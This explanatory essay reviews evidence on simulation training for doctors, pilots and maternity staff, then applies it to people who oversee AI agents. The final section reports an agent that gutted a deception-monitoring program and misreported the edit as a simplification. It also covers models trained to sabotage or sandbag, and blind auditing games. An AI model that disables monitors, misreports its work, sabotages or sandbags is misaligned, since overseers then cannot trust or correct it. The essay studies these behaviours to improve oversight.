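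Airlines were struggling to find pilots at the time, but the shortage has since eased. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Aviation Workforce* (2026), average starting pay for first officers at a sample of regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024. The number of new airline transport pilot certificates rose from 4,449 in 2017 to 9,513 in 2024. In 2025 the airlines GAO consulted said they had enough pilots to fly their planned schedules.

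This supports the union's claim that airlines could attract more pilots by paying more, although GAO also found that the big carriers had slowed their hiring. GAO warned that demand may rise again, because more than half of certified airline pilots will reach the retirement age of 65 within 20 years. None of these figures measures whether a structured course can prepare a pilot as well as extra flight hours can.

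In May 2024 Congress told the FAA to set requirements for a more structured course, the Enhanced Qualification Program, which airlines or approved schools would teach to pilots seeking the reduced-hours certificate. The course would cover cockpit automation and airline procedures, and include practice in simulators of particular aircraft.

The deadline was 16 November 2024. In February 2026, FAA officials told GAO that they had settled the requirements internally but were still reviewing the document that would publish them, and had no date for finishing. In its April 2026 report, GAO recommended that the FAA publish a timeline, and the Department of Transportation agreed. One of the people GAO consulted said that until the requirements are out, aviation schools can't confidently design courses or invest in equipment to meet them.

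The programme could also provide a better test than any existing comparison. Airlines could give its graduates and other new first officers the same unfamiliar emergencies in a simulator, and have assessors mark the pilots without knowing how each had trained. Repeating the test after a year of airline flying would show whether any early difference lasted.

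## Testing whether decisions and outcomes improve at work

Hospitals and airlines pay for simulation to reduce harm to patients and passengers. Evaluators have to check separately whether trainees do better in the simulator, whether they make better decisions at work, and whether patients or passengers fare better, because improvement in one does not guarantee improvement in the next. A doctor may recognise a hidden injury on a screen but miss it in a crowded emergency department. Another may recognise it at work and send the patient to the right hospital, but the patient may still die.

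Improvement is harder to measure at work than in a simulator. In a simulator, everyone can face the same cases and the instructor knows the right answers, but at work every patient is different and somebody has to find out afterwards what the right decision was. Outcomes also depend on many other people's work, and serious harm is often so rare that researchers need thousands of cases to detect a change.

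### Deciding which injured patients to transfer

Deepika Mohan, a trauma surgeon at the University of Pittsburgh, and her colleagues have studied one decision at all three levels. About half of severely injured Americans go first to a hospital that is not a specialised trauma centre, where an emergency physician has to decide quickly whether to transfer them to one. The American College of Surgeons recommends transferring severely injured patients, but these hospitals keep 55% to 80% of them. Failing to transfer a severely injured patient is called undertriage, and transferring someone with minor injuries is called overtriage.

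Some severe injuries, such as an 80-year-old's broken ribs after a fall, may not look dangerous and are easy to overlook. In the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Video Game Improves Emergency Doctor Trauma Triage Decision Making*, Mohan says that an older person with four broken ribs has the same risk of dying as a young person shot in the liver. Hogarth used emergency medicine as his example of a wicked environment, so doctors may keep overlooking these injuries even with experience.

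Mohan's team developed a video game, *Night Shift*, in which the player is a young emergency physician looking for a missing grandfather. Patients arrive during the story, and other characters praise or criticise the player's triage decisions. The team wanted to change physicians' idea of what a severe injury looks like.

Mohan, Farris and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of educational video game versus traditional educational apps*, randomly assigned 368 emergency physicians to spend an hour on either an educational video game or ordinary educational apps. The physicians then treated 10 simulated patients, four of whom had severe injuries. The game group undertriaged 53% of the severe cases, compared with 64% for the app group. The gap remained six months later, at 57% and 74% on a new set of cases, although only 122 of the 200 physicians chosen for the retest completed it.

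*Serious games may improve physician heuristics in trauma triage* (Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a second trial, which added a group with no training. The trial randomly assigned 320 physicians to the adventure game, a puzzle game about comparing patients, text-based teaching or no training. The table shows the difference in undertriage rate, in percentage points, between each trained group and the untrained group.

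| Training | All severe cases | Easily overlooked injuries | Obvious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure game | −18 | −28 | −8 (not significant) |
| Puzzle game | −17 | −18 | −16 |
| Text-based teaching | +8 (not significant) | Similar to no training | Similar to no training |

Physicians reported spending about as long on the texts as on the games, so two hours of thinking about trauma does not by itself explain the benefit. The adventure game helped most with injuries that physicians tend to overlook, which suggests it taught them to recognise more kinds of severe injury.

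### Better recognition or more caution

A physician can reduce undertriage either by getting better at telling severe injuries from minor ones or by transferring more patients with both kinds of injury.

In *An Educational Video Game in Trauma Triage at Nontrauma Centers*, Mohan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects using signal detection theory, which researchers developed for radar operators. They recruited another 800 physicians, gave half of them an updated version of the game, and asked everyone to work through up to 36 simulated cases in 45 minutes. Physicians who had the game undertriaged 22% of severe cases, compared with 38% for the others, but they also overtriaged more often (39% compared with 34%).

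The physicians who played the game were only slightly better at telling severe from minor injuries (d = 0.2), but their willingness to transfer patients rose more (d = 0.6). The researchers had expected the opposite, because they designed the game to improve recognition. Many more physicians in the game group completed the simulation (87% compared with 58%), perhaps because they got to keep a tablet computer. The results held up when the researchers allowed for missing data.

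More caution can still be an improvement. The American College of Surgeons aims for less than 5% undertriage, even if up to half of transfers are unnecessary. By that standard, most physicians were too reluctant to transfer. But training that mainly makes people more cautious will help less where false alarms do more harm. An AI overseer who learned to stop twice as many actions would catch more faults but also block more harmless work.

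### From simulated transfers to real ones

The team then followed the same 800 physicians for a year. The game group played for two hours at first, then had a 20-minute session every quarter. *Using Serious Games to Increase the Implementation of Trauma Triage Guidelines* (Mohan, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to track what happened to 41,073 injured patients aged 65 or over whom the physicians treated. Only 1,738 had severe injuries, about two per physician, so few physicians could have learned much from that year's cases alone.

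| Result for real patients | Game | Usual education | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients not transferred | 402 of 819 (49%) | 527 of 919 (57%) | −7 points (−13 to −0.8) |
| Transferred patients who had minor injuries | – | – | −3 points (−6 to 1) |
| Death or return to hospital within 30 days | – | – | −0.4 points (−5 to 4) |

This is unusually good evidence that a few hours of simulated cases can change decisions at work, because the researchers assigned the training at random and the physicians were treating their own patients. But the true effect could still be much smaller than 7 points, and the trained physicians still kept about half of the patients they should have transferred.

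The improvement was about half as large as in the simulation, where undertriage fell by 16 points. A real transfer also requires finding a bed, arranging transport and sometimes going against a hospital's habit of keeping its patients. Physicians followed the guidelines best in the 30 days after playing, and the effect then faded until the next session. Mohan has suggested trying shorter, more frequent practice, perhaps 90 seconds a week.

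She also takes the overtriage result as a sign that the game improved diagnosis and did not just make physicians more willing to transfer patients. Insurance claims do not record what a physician recognised, but the share of unnecessary transfers did not rise as one would expect if physicians had only become more cautious.

The trial found no improvement in deaths or returns to hospital, but it had little chance of detecting one. If each extra transfer cut a patient's risk of either event by 10 percentage points, seven extra transfers per 100 severely injured patients would lower the rate for the whole group by only 0.7 points. The evidence that patients benefit therefore still depends on separate research into trauma centres.

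### Taking patients off the heart-lung machine

During many heart operations, a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. At the end, the anaesthetist has to return that work to the patient's own heart and lungs. The anaesthetist watches blood pressure and the beating heart, adjusts drugs, and tells the surgeon if the heart is not pumping well enough.

Bruppacher and colleagues (2010), in *Simulation-based training improves physicians' performance in patient care*, tested two ways to teach trainee anaesthetists to take patients off the heart-lung machine. The 20 trainees had little experience of the procedure. Each read the same material and then took one patient off the machine. Half then had two hours in a simulator, and the others had a two-hour interactive seminar. Every trainee did the procedure on a second patient within two weeks and on a third about five weeks after the training.

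Assessors scored the trainees against a checklist of expected actions and a behaviour scale covering awareness, decisions, teamwork and organisation. The groups started at a similar level. On the second patient, the simulator group completed about 90% of the checklist and the seminar group about 75%. The simulator group also scored higher on the behaviour scale, and kept its lead on the third patient.

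Both groups had the same amount of teaching, so the difference probably came from practising in the simulator. But all 60 patients were having planned bypass surgery, and the trainees knew beforehand which task they would perform. The trial therefore shows better management of a difficult but expected event. It was also far too small to show whether the patients recovered better.

### Testing new pilots without telling them

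Aviation researchers tried to measure judgment at work much earlier. A 1970s study for the FAA attributed 52% of fatal accidents in American general aviation (mostly private flying) to faulty decisions. The FAA then paid for courses to teach student pilots judgment.

*Private Pilot Judgment Training in Flight School Settings* (Diehl and Lester, 1987) tested one such course at ordinary flying schools. Students read a manual that described five dangerous ways of thinking, such as impulsiveness and a feeling of invulnerability, and gave a reply to each. Instructors had 50 practice scenarios to work into their usual lessons.

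About six months after the pilots qualified, the researchers offered them a free flight, supposedly to help revise aeronautical charts. The observer who came along had planted hazards, such as a loosened fuel cap and an empty bottle near the pedals. Soon after the engine started, the observer moved to climb out while the propeller was turning. In the air, the observer asked for risky manoeuvres, such as a low, steep turn over a building to take a photograph. Each pilot faced 12 such tests without knowing they were being scored.

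Pilots who had taken the course made the safe choice 70% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had not. Because the test was disguised, it is a better measure of everyday behaviour than most simulator checks, in which trainees know something is about to go wrong.

The study had only 45 pilots, and the researchers did not assign the training at random. Untrained pilots also averaged 48% with one observer and 74% with another. Among pilots who flew with the same observer, the trained group scored only 4 to 8 points higher, so some of the 10-point gap probably came from the different mix of observers in each group.

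The safe choice was also almost always the cautious one, so a pilot who refused every unusual request would have scored well. The test therefore could not separate good judgment from a habit of saying no. A fairer test would have included requests that sounded odd but were safe.

Diehl (1990), in *The Effectiveness of Aeronautical Decisionmaking Training*, reviewed six studies and reported that training in decision-making reduced pilots' errors by between 8% and 46%. These are relative reductions, so they are larger than the changes in score. In the study with Lester, for example, poor decisions fell from 40% to 30% of the tests, a relative reduction of 25%. Diehl had helped run several of the earlier experiments. Most of their participants were students in their late teens or early twenties on intensive courses, where a new programme might work better than it would elsewhere. In one of these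 experiments, 17 pilots improved from 53% to 62% after studying the manual alone, but there was no untrained group to show how much of the gain came from taking the test twice.

These courses relied heavily on reading and discussion. *A Simulator-Based Approach to Training in Aeronautical Decision Making* (Connolly, 1986) tested a version built around a simulator, but the trained group had only 16 pilots.

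Diehl also reported that a large commercial operator's accident rate fell by 54% after it adopted the materials. An FAA circular cites the same figure for an operator flying about 400,000 hours a year. Companies often introduce safety training after a bad run of accidents, when the rate would probably have fallen anyway, and they may make other changes at the same time. Without a similar operator for comparison, the figure is weak evidence that the course reduced accidents.

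### What counts as the alternative

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (David Cook and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies, most of which compared simulation with no training. The effects below are on the same scale as d.

| What researchers measured | Average effect compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 |
| Technique in a test setting | 1.09 |
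| Behaviour with real patients | 0.81 |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 |

The effects were smaller at work than in tests, as one would expect if only part of what trainees learn carries over. But the figures come from different studies, so the table does not compare the same trainees in tests and at work.

A later review, *Patient Outcomes in Simulation-Based Medical Education* (Zendejas, Brydges and colleagues, 2013), looked more closely at effects on patients, covering 50 studies with 3,221 trainees and 16,742 patients. Simulation had a moderate average effect of 0.47 compared with no training. Its effect compared with other kinds of teaching was 0.36, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.06 to 0.78).

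The two comparisons suit different decisions. A comparison with no training suits a hospital that has no training for an emergency and wants to know whether simulation is better than nothing. It will overstate the benefit of a simulator for a hospital that already runs a good seminar and is deciding whether to pay for a simulator as well, because the measured benefit includes what any teaching would have achieved.

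The result against other teaching is uncertain, but it doesn't show that seminars work equally well. It comes from only nine comparisons, and the interval includes both a large benefit and no benefit. The result also depends on which kind of teaching is used for comparison. In Mohan's 2018 trial, text-based teaching was no better than nothing, so it was easy for the games to beat. Bruppacher's interactive seminar was probably harder to beat.

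Most of the 50 studies were about procedures, including 34 on managing the airway, examining the gut with a camera or inserting central lines. The review is therefore much stronger evidence about technique than about judgment, as is the fall in central-line infections described earlier.

### Fewer injured newborns in Bristol

Maternity staff have tested emergency drills on a larger scale than most other clinicians. One such emergency is shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's head is born but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff have only minutes to free the baby, and pulling hard on the head can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm.

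Staff can usually free the shoulder by changing the mother's position or moving the baby. They often start with the McRoberts position, bending the mother's legs back towards her abdomen. They can also press above the mother's pubic bone, rotate the baby or deliver the arm that lies further back.

In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol began a one-day course in childbirth emergencies, later called PROMPT, for all its maternity staff. It included a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott and colleagues, 2008) compared records from the four years before the course with four years after it began. Injuries at birth fell from 30 in 324 cases of shoulder dystocia (9.3%) to 6 in 262 (2.3%). *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016) added data from a later period.

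| Period | Cases of shoulder dystocia | Staff used at least one recognised manoeuvre | Babies with brachial plexus injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99, before training | 324 | 150 (46%) | 24 (7.4%) |
| 2001–04 | 262 | 241 (92%) | 6 (2.3%) |
| 2009–12 | 562 | 561 (99.8%) | 7 (1.3%) |

These results are more convincing than a fall in injuries alone because treatment also changed in the way one would expect if the drills had prevented the injuries. Staff used the McRoberts position in 29% of cases before the training and 87% afterwards, and records of excessive pulling fell from 17% to 9%.

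Still, the study covered only one hospital and had no comparison group. Trained staff may also have written better notes, which would exaggerate the change in treatment. The number of recorded cases more than doubled between the second and third periods, perhaps because there were more births or because staff recorded milder cases. Recording more mild cases would lower the percentage of cases with an injury, but it would not explain why the number of nerve injuries fell from 24 to 7.

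### The Scottish trial

Researchers then tested PROMPT in 12 large Scottish maternity units. *THISTLE* (2017), the trial's protocol, explains that earlier evidence came mainly from single hospitals whose staff had adopted the training early and enthusiastically. The trial tested whether ordinary units could get the same benefit.

Every unit was due to receive the training, but the researchers randomly chose when. They divided the units into three groups of four, and a new group was to start every six months. This design, called a stepped wedge, lets researchers compare trained and untrained units at the same time, so they can account for changes that affect all units. Four staff from each unit attended a two-day course for trainers, then returned to train their colleagues.

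The main measure was the share of babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. Staff give this score, out of 10, for a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (2025), a review of the evidence on the course, reports that 1,291 of 87,204 babies had a low score. The share with a low score rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% afterwards.

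That rise does not show that the training did harm, because scores may have been worsening for other reasons. When the researchers adjusted for time and analysed units by their assigned start dates, the odds of a low score were 21% lower with training. The confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher, so the result was not quite statistically significant.

But some units had started early or late, and two never ran the course. When the researchers used the actual start dates, the apparent benefit disappeared (odds ratio 1.01, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.22). If the training had worked, correcting the dates should usually have made the benefit clearer. This second analysis loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the units that started late may have differed from the others, but it is a reason not to treat the first result as a near success. The University of Aberdeen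 reports no impact from the training "as implemented" and lists a five-year follow-up as still under way.

### Why Bristol and Scotland might differ

One explanation is that the Scottish units did not adopt the training as fully. At Southmead, the course's designers worked in the hospital and kept improving it. In Scotland, a small team had to learn the course in two days and find time to train everyone else. *How to be a very safe maternity unit*, a study based on observing Southmead's staff, notes that results were also modest in an Australian state where some sites could not run the programme as intended. It also cautions that features of Southmead other than the course may have contributed to its safety record.

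The Scottish data only partly support this explanation. If units needed time to establish the training, results should have improved the longer they ran it, but they did not, even after two years or more. Poor adoption remains possible, because a unit's start date does not show how many staff attended or how well the instructors taught them.

The choice of outcome may also matter, because Scotland could have matched Bristol's success with shoulder dystocia without a clear change in the trial's main measure, the rate of low Apgar scores. Shoulder dystocia affected about 2% of births in Bristol, and the training there was followed by about 1.4 fewer injuries per 1,000 births. In the Scottish trial, about 15 babies per 1,000 had a low Apgar score. Even if every prevented injury had also prevented a low score, that rate would have fallen by only about a tenth. The actual fall would be smaller,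 because many babies with arm injuries have normal scores.

A Dutch trial that Fransen and colleagues published in 2017 fits this idea. The researchers randomly assigned 24 maternity units either to send their teams for a day's training at a simulation centre or to carry on as usual. The training made no difference to a combined measure of complications, but it roughly halved the odds of injury from shoulder dystocia. The confidence interval for that reduction ran from 1% to 75%, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

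However, the outcome measure can't explain the whole difference. Draycott's team had already reported in 2006 that the rate of low Apgar scores at Southmead, in Bristol, fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000 births after the training. The Scottish researchers chose the measure because it had improved there.

A third possibility is that Scottish care was already better. Before the training in Bristol, staff used no recognised manoeuvre in more than half of shoulder dystocia cases, so even basic teaching could help a great deal. By the time of the Scottish trial, more than a decade later, advice to practise these emergencies was common, so many staff may already have known the manoeuvres. If so, the untrained Scottish units were closer to a group that had received other instruction than to one that had received none.

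This could explain a smaller effect on shoulder dystocia, but it doesn't fit the Apgar scores well. The Scottish units started with a higher rate of low scores than Southmead, and the units with historically high rates still did worse than the others during the trial. The Scottish units therefore seemed to have room to improve, although hospitals may score babies differently.

The drills probably prevented nerve injuries in Bristol, because staff began using the manoeuvres they were taught and the injury those manoeuvres are meant to prevent became rarer. The evidence that the course improves newborns' general condition is much weaker. A hospital that adopts the course should check how its staff treat shoulder dystocia as well as its Apgar scores. If the scores don't improve, it can then tell whether staff didn't change their practice or the change didn't help.

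### Team training and surgical deaths

*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) reports the results of a programme meant to improve teamwork in the operating theatres of the US Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for military veterans. Staff spent about two months preparing, then attended a day of training based on crew resource management. They learned to challenge one another about safety and to hold a checklist-guided briefing before each operation and a debrief after it. Coaches telephoned the hospitals every quarter for a year to help them keep this up.

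| Hospitals | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the start | Deaths per 1,000 operations at the end | Fall in the annual death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 with the programme | 17 | 14 | 18% |
| 34 without it yet | 15 | 14 | 7% (not significant) |

The fall was also larger in hospitals that had run the programme for longer, as one would expect if the programme worked. When the researchers matched hospitals with similar characteristics, the fall was about 50% greater in the trained group.

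But they did not choose the hospitals at random, and the trained ones began with a higher death rate. Both groups ended at the same rate, so part of the improvement at the trained hospitals may have been a return to normal after a bad period. The programme also included little simulation. Staff learned through lectures, videos and discussion, then changed what they did before and after every operation. If deaths fell because of the briefings, this is evidence for a better routine, which staff used every day and so had little chance to forget.

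Nielsen and colleagues (2007) did assign hospitals at random, and their results were less encouraging. They studied 15 American maternity units, some of which received teamwork training based on crew resource management. Among more than 28,000 births, the training made no significant difference to the rate of harmful outcomes. Trained staff did start emergency caesareans sooner, making the first cut about 21 minutes after the decision, compared with 33 minutes in the other hospitals. This was one of many measures, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that teams can become faster without a detectable benefit to patients.

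Few studies of simulated crisis training measure behaviour at work or effects on patients. Boet and colleagues (2014), in *Transfer of Learning and Patient Outcome in Simulated Crisis Resource Management*, screened more than 7,000 papers and found only nine that did. They concluded that the skills carried over to clinical work and might improve patient outcomes, including by reducing deaths. Nine studies, covering different teams and emergencies, are too few to show how large the benefit is or which part of the training produces it.

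Aviation has used this training for longer but has no better evidence on outcomes. In *Team Training in the Skies* (2001), Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of it. Crews generally liked the courses, learned from them and worked together better afterwards, though evaluators saw this better teamwork mostly in simulators. The reviewers could not establish whether flying became safer, partly because accidents are so rare.

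### Which results show better judgment

Few of these studies come close to testing judgment at work, with no procedure to settle the decision.

| Training | What improved outside the simulator | What that is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma-triage game | Transfers of severely injured patients | Recognising a serious case, being readier to act, or both |
| Heart-lung machine simulation | Checklist and behaviour scores with real patients | Technique and procedure, with some evidence of better decisions |
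| Pilot judgment courses | Safe choices on a disguised test flight | Caution and alertness to hazards |
| Shoulder dystocia drills | Use of manoeuvres and fewer nerve injuries | Technique and procedure |
| Veterans' surgical team programme | Possibly fewer deaths | Teamwork and better routines |

The triage trial comes closest because nobody told the physicians which patients were severely injured. But once physicians recognise the injury, a guideline determines the decision, and the patients had the kinds of injury that the game had taught. The trial therefore doesn't show that the physicians would handle an unfamiliar problem better. Landman's experiment on varied practice left the same question open.

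Researchers can count missed injuries in claims data because hospitals eventually diagnose them. To test judgment more fully, they would need to study other decisions whose right answer becomes clear later, and count unnecessary interventions as well as missed problems. They could also slip disguised cases into ordinary work, as Diehl and Lester did, provided that caution is the wrong answer in some of them.

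## What AI overseers judge and what they could practise on

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running commands and writing code. Overseers seldom watch every step, and mostly read the agent's records and output to decide whether to trust them. They may have to decide whether an agent's record of actions shows a problem, whether a model has a hidden fault, whether a piece of automated research is sound, and whether to halt a run in progress.

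Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, regular cues and prompt feedback, may hold for only some of these decisions. Few researchers have measured either condition directly, so some of the answers below are inferences from how overseers work.

| Decision | Are the signs of a fault regular? | Does the overseer learn the right answer at work? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the record of actions show a problem? | Partly | Soon for visible failures, rarely for silent ones |
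| Does the model have a hidden fault? | Unknown for faults that arise naturally | Almost never |
| Is the research sound? | Partly, though experts often disagree | Slowly, if at all |
| Should the run stop? | Unknown | Only if the run continues, and often late |

### Reading an agent's record of actions

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, give an example from tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An agent receives a request to repair a program that watches other AI systems for signs of deception. The program is crashing because it has run out of memory. The agent empties the lists of suspicious phrases that the program searches for, then reports that it has simplified the program and fixed the crash. An overseer who read only the report would approve the work, and would have to compare the report with the edits to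 see that the program could no longer detect anything.

People could learn to detect some faults by looking for a mismatch between what an agent reports and what it changed. Other faults leave no mismatch, because the agent misunderstood the task and accurately reports doing the wrong thing.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who checked a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then tried a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An instructor who judged overseers by speed or confidence would have thought the new display made them better at the job.

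In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At the same rates, an overseer reviewing 1,000 ratings, 10 of them faulty, would catch four or five of the faults and raise about 99 false alarms. About a quarter of the ratings in the study had planted errors, and people may catch a smaller share of them when errors are rarer.

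Overseers also have to choose what to check. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked groups of people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most started by grading every test themselves and comparing their marks with the system's. Some then proposed concentrating on the tests where a mistake was more likely or would matter more, such as those with full marks, no marks or an unusual answer, and those where a lost point meant failing. An overseer who redoes all the work will not keep up with a fast system, so choosing what to check is a skill worth practising.

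A person's attention may be most useful for checks that software does badly. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counts who caught which errors when one person worked with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by the agents that did the detailed work. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The counts come from corrections, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

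At work, an overseer soon hears about a fault that crashes a program, but a fault that gives slightly wrong results may go unnoticed for months, and by then nobody may connect it with the person who approved the work. But practice cases are easy to make, because an instructor can plant a fault in correct work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output during ordinary work and recording whether the overseer catches them. This resembles the disguised test flights that Diehl and Lester gave to new pilots, and would provide overseers with feedback that the job otherwise lacks.

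### Finding a hidden fault in a model

Before releasing a model, a company may ask auditors to look for faults that show up only in certain circumstances. For example, a model might work well for most users but sabotage one kind of task. It might also sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on tests for dangerous abilities. The auditors question the model, read transcripts of its behaviour and sometimes examine its internal workings.

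Auditors can hardly learn this skill from real audits, because when they clear a model and nothing goes wrong, the model may be sound or may have a fault that nobody has triggered yet. A model with a planted fault solves this problem because its builders know what is wrong with it. In a blind audit, one group trains some models to have a fault and leaves others without it, and a second group tries to work out which are which. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early version in 2025 with a single model that had a hidden objective, and three of the four teams found the objective.

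Treutlein's team used the format to test Anthropic's audits. They trained three models to sabotage work at the company and added two benign ones. An automated assistant ran about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in the company's real audits then had two hours to classify all five models, and got every one right. Random guessing would achieve this about once in 32 attempts. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

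Working alone, the assistant exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these were lost in its summaries and averages because all five models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Trainees could practise checking the worst individual cases even when an average looks normal.

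Treutlein and colleagues state several limits. They had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes sabotaged work openly. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it. A model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it recognised an audit and behaved well during it. However, the benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made them harder to tell from the saboteurs.

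Auditors did badly in a tougher exercise. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models, two of which sandbagged, and tried to make them hard to classify. It could give the benign models harmless quirks that might look suspicious. An audit team of three or four people had to identify which models sandbagged.

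| Exercise | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overt saboteurs | 2 hours for one auditor | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbagging contest, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Sandbagging contest, second phase | 80 more person-hours, with extra methods | 2 of 5 |

Random guessing would get two or three of the five right on average. In the first phase, the team missed one sandbagger and accused all three benign models. An exercise with no benign models would have hidden that second weakness, and an auditor trained on it could do well by accusing every model.

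The audit team had already played a trial game with five simpler models and learned the results. That practice did not prepare them for the final game, but the models in it were so much harder that nobody can tell whether the practice helped at all. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate how often such methods work from one team and ten models.

They have released their models, along with a demonstration anyone can play. The bigger obstacle to practice is time. A trainee could do a two-hour audit every week, but couldn't often repeat an exercise that takes four people a full week each. An instructor could instead give trainees a few dozen conversations from a model with a known answer and ask only whether the model needs further investigation.

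Nobody knows how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. A model trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than one that learned to by accident, since it need not reason about what it is doing. But Taylor's team also think a real sandbagger might be harder to catch if it adapted to the auditors' methods. Until auditors have confirmed some natural cases, an overseer's success on planted faults doesn't show that they can find natural ones.

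### Judging automated research

An AI agent can now take a research question, run experiments and write a paper with little help. The overseer has to decide whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, often without time to repeat the work.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a way to get informed verdicts on such papers. They took the central questions of two unpublished studies that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One study was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. Researchers from the original studies then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

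Reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but gave up their most promising ideas after small, weak tests. In one paper, the agent tried a few ways to detect unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings. When these failed, it concluded that no such method would work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

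Some of these signs are regular enough to teach. An overseer can check whether the sample was large enough, who chose the examples and whether the conclusion goes further than the tests. The agents' own automated reviews raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Trainees could practise separating fatal flaws from minor ones by ranking a paper's flaws and comparing their ranking with the original author's, as in Klein's ShadowBox method.

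Experience with earlier AI systems may be a poor guide to where the next one will fail. Before seeing any results, 12 of the project's collaborators predicted what the agents would do. Ten rightly expected shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not take. But nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on errors, which did not happen. A second trial on one of the project's questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so the signs held across two models of the same period. Newer models may fail in other ways, so practice cases will need replacing regularly.

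Feedback on research is slow and often unreliable. A false result may stand for years before somebody tries to repeat it. Peer review is faster but inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which separate NeurIPS committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. An instructor therefore can't treat conference acceptance as the correct answer to a practice case.

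The original authors' verdicts are better informed, since they had spent months on the same questions. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The scores were so low that these biases probably didn't change the outcome, though they could matter for a borderline paper. The researchers have released the reviews, along with the agent's logs for the study that is now public.

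Two rejected papers can show trainees what bad automated research looks like, but can't test whether trainees recognise good work. Kirgis's team make the same point about the agents' automated reviewers. The agents' self-reviews never recommended acceptance, but both papers were poor, so nobody can tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad or rejected everything. An instructor would need sound papers as well, and could make matched pairs by planting one serious error in a copy of each.

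### Deciding whether to halt a run

Halting a run differs from the other decisions because the overseer has to act before the evidence is complete. Stopping a harmless run wastes time and money, but waiting may allow irreversible damage.

Manheim and Homewood argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) that people can intervene usefully only if they understand the system and can act before the harm occurs. Some systems work too fast for that, and others make changes whose effects even their developers don't understand, as often happens with edits to a large codebase. Practice won't help an overseer who has two seconds to judge a thousand actions, so such systems need automatic limits instead. Training is worthwhile for slower runs, where a person has minutes or hours to notice that something is wrong.

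Feedback on the decision to stop a run is uneven. If an overseer stops it, nobody finds out what the AI would have done next. If the overseer lets it continue and no harm follows, the decision may have been right or just lucky. Manheim and Homewood also warn that feedback can hide errors. Their example is predictive policing, where software predicts crime in an area, police go there and record more of it, and the records seem to confirm the prediction.

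Reports of real accidents and near misses can supply some of the missing outcomes. Manheim and Homewood argue that reviewing a failure can help prevent a repeat. They add that companies have an incentive to hide failures, or at least not to look hard for them, so such reports may be scarce.

An instructor could turn a report into a scenario, much as an interviewer does with a pilot's memory of an emergency. At each point where someone could have noticed a problem, trainees would see only what the staff could have seen at the time and would decide whether to continue, look further or stop.

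Incident reports have weaknesses as teaching material. Their writers know the outcome, so they tend to select the events that led to it and leave out the many that looked odd but meant nothing. Trainees may also know the outcome from the news. The outcome shows that somebody should have stopped the run, but not how early a reasonable person could have known that. As with the smoke scenario, experienced people would have to settle that without knowing the outcome. The instructor also needs records of runs that looked strange but were harmless, which companies have less reason to publish.

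### Do people improve with practice and feedback?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to practise judging AI agents' work with or without feedback and then tested both groups on new cases. Two recent studies come close.

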